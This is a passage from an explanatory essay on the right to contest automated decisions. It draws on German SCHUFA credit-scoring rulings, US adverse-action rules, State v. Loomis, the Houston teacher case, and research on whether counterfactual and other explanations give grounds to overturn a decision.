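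The right does not cover the scientific soundness of the scoring model. Pfitzer reports that the court rejected a claim under the GDPR to have a score's "Aussagekraft" (significance or informative value) explained. A consumer can therefore learn that SCHUFA gave past defaults a heavy weight, but not necessarily how often people with the same score went on to pay. That repayment rate might be more useful to someone who thinks the weight is wrong. German law may yet go further than the GDPR here. Blasek (2025), in conference slides, lists a score's significance among the items an earlier draft of § 37a would have required bureaus to explain.

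In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a comment for the German outlet Netzpolitik, Beata Hubrig (2026) argues that the requirement of harm is a serious mistake. She thinks people should be able to examine such systems before these deny them a loan or a flat. In her view, the judgments reduce a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

The criticism is fair when it comes to the weights. If a model treats a whole group badly, its members are better off finding out before they apply for anything. But people can still ask for their stored data at any time, and they can spot a payment wrongly recorded as missed without knowing the weights. The ruling therefore hinders scrutiny of the method much more than the correction of errors.

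In spring 2026, SCHUFA began replacing the disputed scores with a new one that uses twelve criteria. Blasek notes that the old system used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, and quotes a description of over 100 of them as partly hard to explain. SCHUFA says that it started work on transparency in 2022, before the first European ruling, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to the courts. Hubrig doubts that the twelve criteria are as transparent as SCHUFA claims, but a shorter list should make it easier to give the explanations that the judges now demand.

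### Reasons and due process in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant can get a statement of the specific principal reasons. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The rule covers both human and automated decisions, so it applies however large a part the computer played.

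The required statement is short, however. The official commentary on the rule says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. So a notice can give "length of employment" as a reason without stating whether it was too short or how much longer would have been enough.

The commentary also lets the lender pick the reasons for a scored application by comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. Some invented averages show how this choice affects the first lender's points table.

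| | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 25 | 20 | 32 |
| Time in job | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Payment record | 15 | 25 | 28 |

The largest shortfall is in the payment record under the first comparison (10 points) and in time in the job under the second (14 points). A notice based on either comparison could be lawful. If the missed payment was the bank's error, the first notice would alert the applicant to it immediately, but the second might not if it gave only the top reason.

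The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute false entries in their credit reports and requires the credit bureau to investigate. But American law has no general equivalent of the European right to contest an automated decision. People have instead challenged secret scores used by public bodies under the constitutional guarantee of due process, with mixed results.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin after police linked him to a car used in a drive-by shooting. Before sending him to prison, the judge saw his scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting rearrest, which rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records used to calculate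 the scores, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

The court did require future reports to warn judges, for example, that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities. Judges are not allowed to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It seems doubtful that a written warning can prevent such use. In the experiments on reliance, people often followed wrong advice, and a judge may not know how much a high score has influenced a sentence.

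Teachers in Houston had more success in court. The school district rated them partly on how much their pupils' test results had improved, as calculated by a private company's statistical model, and could dismiss teachers with low ratings. The company would not release its code, and the district did not check the results. Errors could also be hard to fix, because recalculating one teacher's score could change the scores of others. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

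The Houston judge did not think the company had to give up its secrets, but wrote that if a secret method can't meet the standard of due process, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions. This is stricter than the European approach, in which a court may look at the secret and tell the affected person only part of it. The Wisconsin court thought it was enough that Loomis could check his inputs, whereas the Houston judge thought the teachers also had to be able to check the calculation.

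### Whether an explanation can overturn a decision

A person may win the right to an explanation, but the explanation may not oblige anyone to change the decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) work out what would create that obligation. They judge decision-makers by the decision-makers' own principles, because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court.

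A lender wants to lend to people who will repay and to refuse people who won't. A decision that does this is normatively correct. The lender can't see the future, however, so it sets a pass mark τ and approves people whose chance of repayment exceeds it:

approve if p(x) > τ

Here x stands for the person's features, such as income and payment record, and p(x) is the true share of people with those features who repay. A decision that follows this rule is epistemically correct. The lender has only a model's estimate of p and its own records of x, and either may be wrong.

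The two standards can give very different results. Suppose 0.72 is exactly right for people like the loan applicant. If the pass mark is 0.80 and 100 of them are refused, each refusal is epistemically correct. But 72 of them would have repaid, so 72 refusals are normatively incorrect, and nobody can tell which ones.

To contest a decision, a person therefore needs evidence that it was wrong by one of these standards. Freiesleben and colleagues show that three common kinds of explanation do not provide this evidence, even when the person's intuitions about lending are right.

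The first is the counterfactual. Suppose the lender tells an applicant earning 28,000 that 28,050 would have been enough. The applicant may reply that two such similar people should get the same decision. If so, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the hypothetical approval rather than the actual refusal. The applicant's principle is also doubtful, since any pass mark will put some nearly identical people on opposite sides.

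LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's outputs near one case, and a surprising result would be a coefficient with the wrong sign. If higher income appears to lower the score when it should raise it, and the simple model fits closely enough, the opaque model's estimate must be wrong somewhere near that case. This is even weaker evidence that the refusal was wrong, because the model might give someone 0.70 instead of 0.72, and the refusal would be correct with either score.

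The third kind, called an anchor, is a rule that nearly always determines the model's decision for cases near the one being explained, such as "refuse anyone with a missed payment". Suppose this rule holds in 95 percent of nearby cases with a missed payment, and an applicant believes that a secure job should be enough for approval. If more than 5 percent of all nearby cases have both a missed payment and a secure job, the model must refuse at least one of them. That refusal is wrong by the applicant's standard, but it may not be the applicant's own.

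Freiesleben and colleagues describe these findings as errors "somewhere". Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so a lender could admit to one and still stand by its decision. An auditor might give the same evidence more weight, because a wrong sign for income is a good reason to inspect the whole model.

### Wrong inputs, rival models and neglected evidence

The first of their stronger grounds is a wrong input, which leads more directly to a reversal than any other ground. The missed payment on the loan applicant's record was the bank's error, and with a clean record the model's output is 0.81, above the pass mark of 0.80. If the applicant can prove the error, the lender has to grant the loan or stop trusting its own model.

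Proof of the error comes from outside the model, such as from a bank statement, and the explanation only shows that the error mattered. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting people see the data about them and query the model with corrected values. The correction has to cover every error, though. If the lender had also recorded too high an income for the applicant, correcting both errors might bring the output back below 0.80.

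Predictive multiplicity is a second ground. Suppose the lender repeats its whole process for building a model 100 times with different random choices, and 30 of the resulting models would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 70 of the models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

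chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the two shares

The rival models must come from the lender's own process, and nobody may pick them to suit the applicant. Otherwise an applicant could keep searching until they found a model that gave a favourable result. So the other model that gave the applicant 0.83 would count only if the lender could just as easily have ended up with it.

This ground seems weaker than the first. The 30 percent measures how unreliable the process is for people like the applicant, but it does not show that the refusal was wrong, and 70 of the 100 models also produce a refusal. The formula also can't detect a mistake that all the models share. If they all learned from the same biased records, they might all produce a refusal, and the lower limit would be zero. A split among the models is a good reason for a person to review the case, but probably not for an automatic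 reversal.

The third ground is relevant evidence that the model never considered. For example, the applicant might start a better-paid job next month, and the model has no input for that. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should use all the evidence they have. They offer a proof that, with ideal models, additional evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions.

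That proof works if the pass mark is one half, but it can fail at 0.80. Suppose 200 applicants each have an 85 percent chance of repaying. The lender approves them all and 30 default, so it makes 30 mistakes. The lender then learns from new evidence that half have a 95 percent chance of repaying and half a 75 percent chance. It now refuses the second group, so it makes 5 bad loans and turns away 75 people who would have repaid, a total of 80 mistakes.

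The new evidence is still worth having. A pass mark of 0.80 implies that a bad loan costs four times as much as a lost good one, and with that weighting the total cost falls from 120 to 95. This is a better result for the lender, but it does not necessarily mean that the lender treats more people correctly.

An applicant who offers new evidence also has to persuade the lender that the job matters. A model that has never been given such information cannot calculate how much it matters. The applicant therefore needs somebody at the lender with the authority to consider it, as the Consumer Credit Directive now requires.

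Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people access to much of what they need to contest a decision. On their reading, the right to express a point of view would let people submit new evidence, and the right to an explanation could let them query the model and get information about rival models. They admit that this would be costly and might expose trade secrets, but reply that a right to contest is worthless without the means to use it.

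The Federal Court of Justice's reading of the GDPR weakens part of this argument in Germany. If people can't demand to know how informative a score is, they probably can't demand to know how many equally good models would have given a different one. The claim about wrong inputs has much better support, because the GDPR lets people see their data and have errors corrected, and both European and German judges have asked for explanations that show how the data affected the result.

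The framework also assumes that the lender wants to get the decision right by its own standards. A lender that gains from a wrong decision has no incentive to get it right. The Australian department that kept using its averaging rule after losing individual Robodebt appeals had no such incentive either. In these cases, someone other than the decision-maker has to judge the evidence.

### The case for counterfactuals

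Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals partly to help people contest decisions, arguing that people who know which facts made the difference are better able to exercise their right to do so. Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* why the idea remains attractive. Counterfactuals need little computation, work with any model and do not reveal its internal workings. They are also easy to understand, since children learn to reason this way between the ages of about five and twelve.

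But a counterfactual can serve two competing purposes. It can help people change their situation to get a better decision next time, which researchers call recourse, or it can help them contest the decision already made. An applicant who learns that an income of 33,000 would have been enough may spend a year trying to earn more. Doing so means accepting the refusal, so the applicant may never discover that the missed payment was an error.

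Huang and Grote define contestability as having enough information to demand that someone revoke a decision. They distinguish this from justifying the use of a model at all, which experts have to do based on the model's overall record. They are mostly pessimistic about counterfactuals. When a faulty decision comes from wrong data or a computing error, a counterfactual is an inefficient way to find the fault. Sometimes the information a person needs is too complex for a counterfactual to convey, or concerns something that no change of inputs would reveal.

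This is consistent with the result for the loan applicant, who happened to receive the counterfactual that helped find the error. With another measure of distance, the search would have returned the statement about income, which is true but would not have helped.

Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people choose the alternatives themselves and put a limited number of them to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues make much the same recommendation, although they start from the limits of explanations. Limiting the queries would make the model harder to copy, but people would have to know what to ask. With three queries for 20 inputs, the applicant could easily miss the input that mattered. The copy of the file that Article 15 guarantees would show a payment wrongly recorded as missed, and the applicant could use the first query to test whether that error affected the decision.
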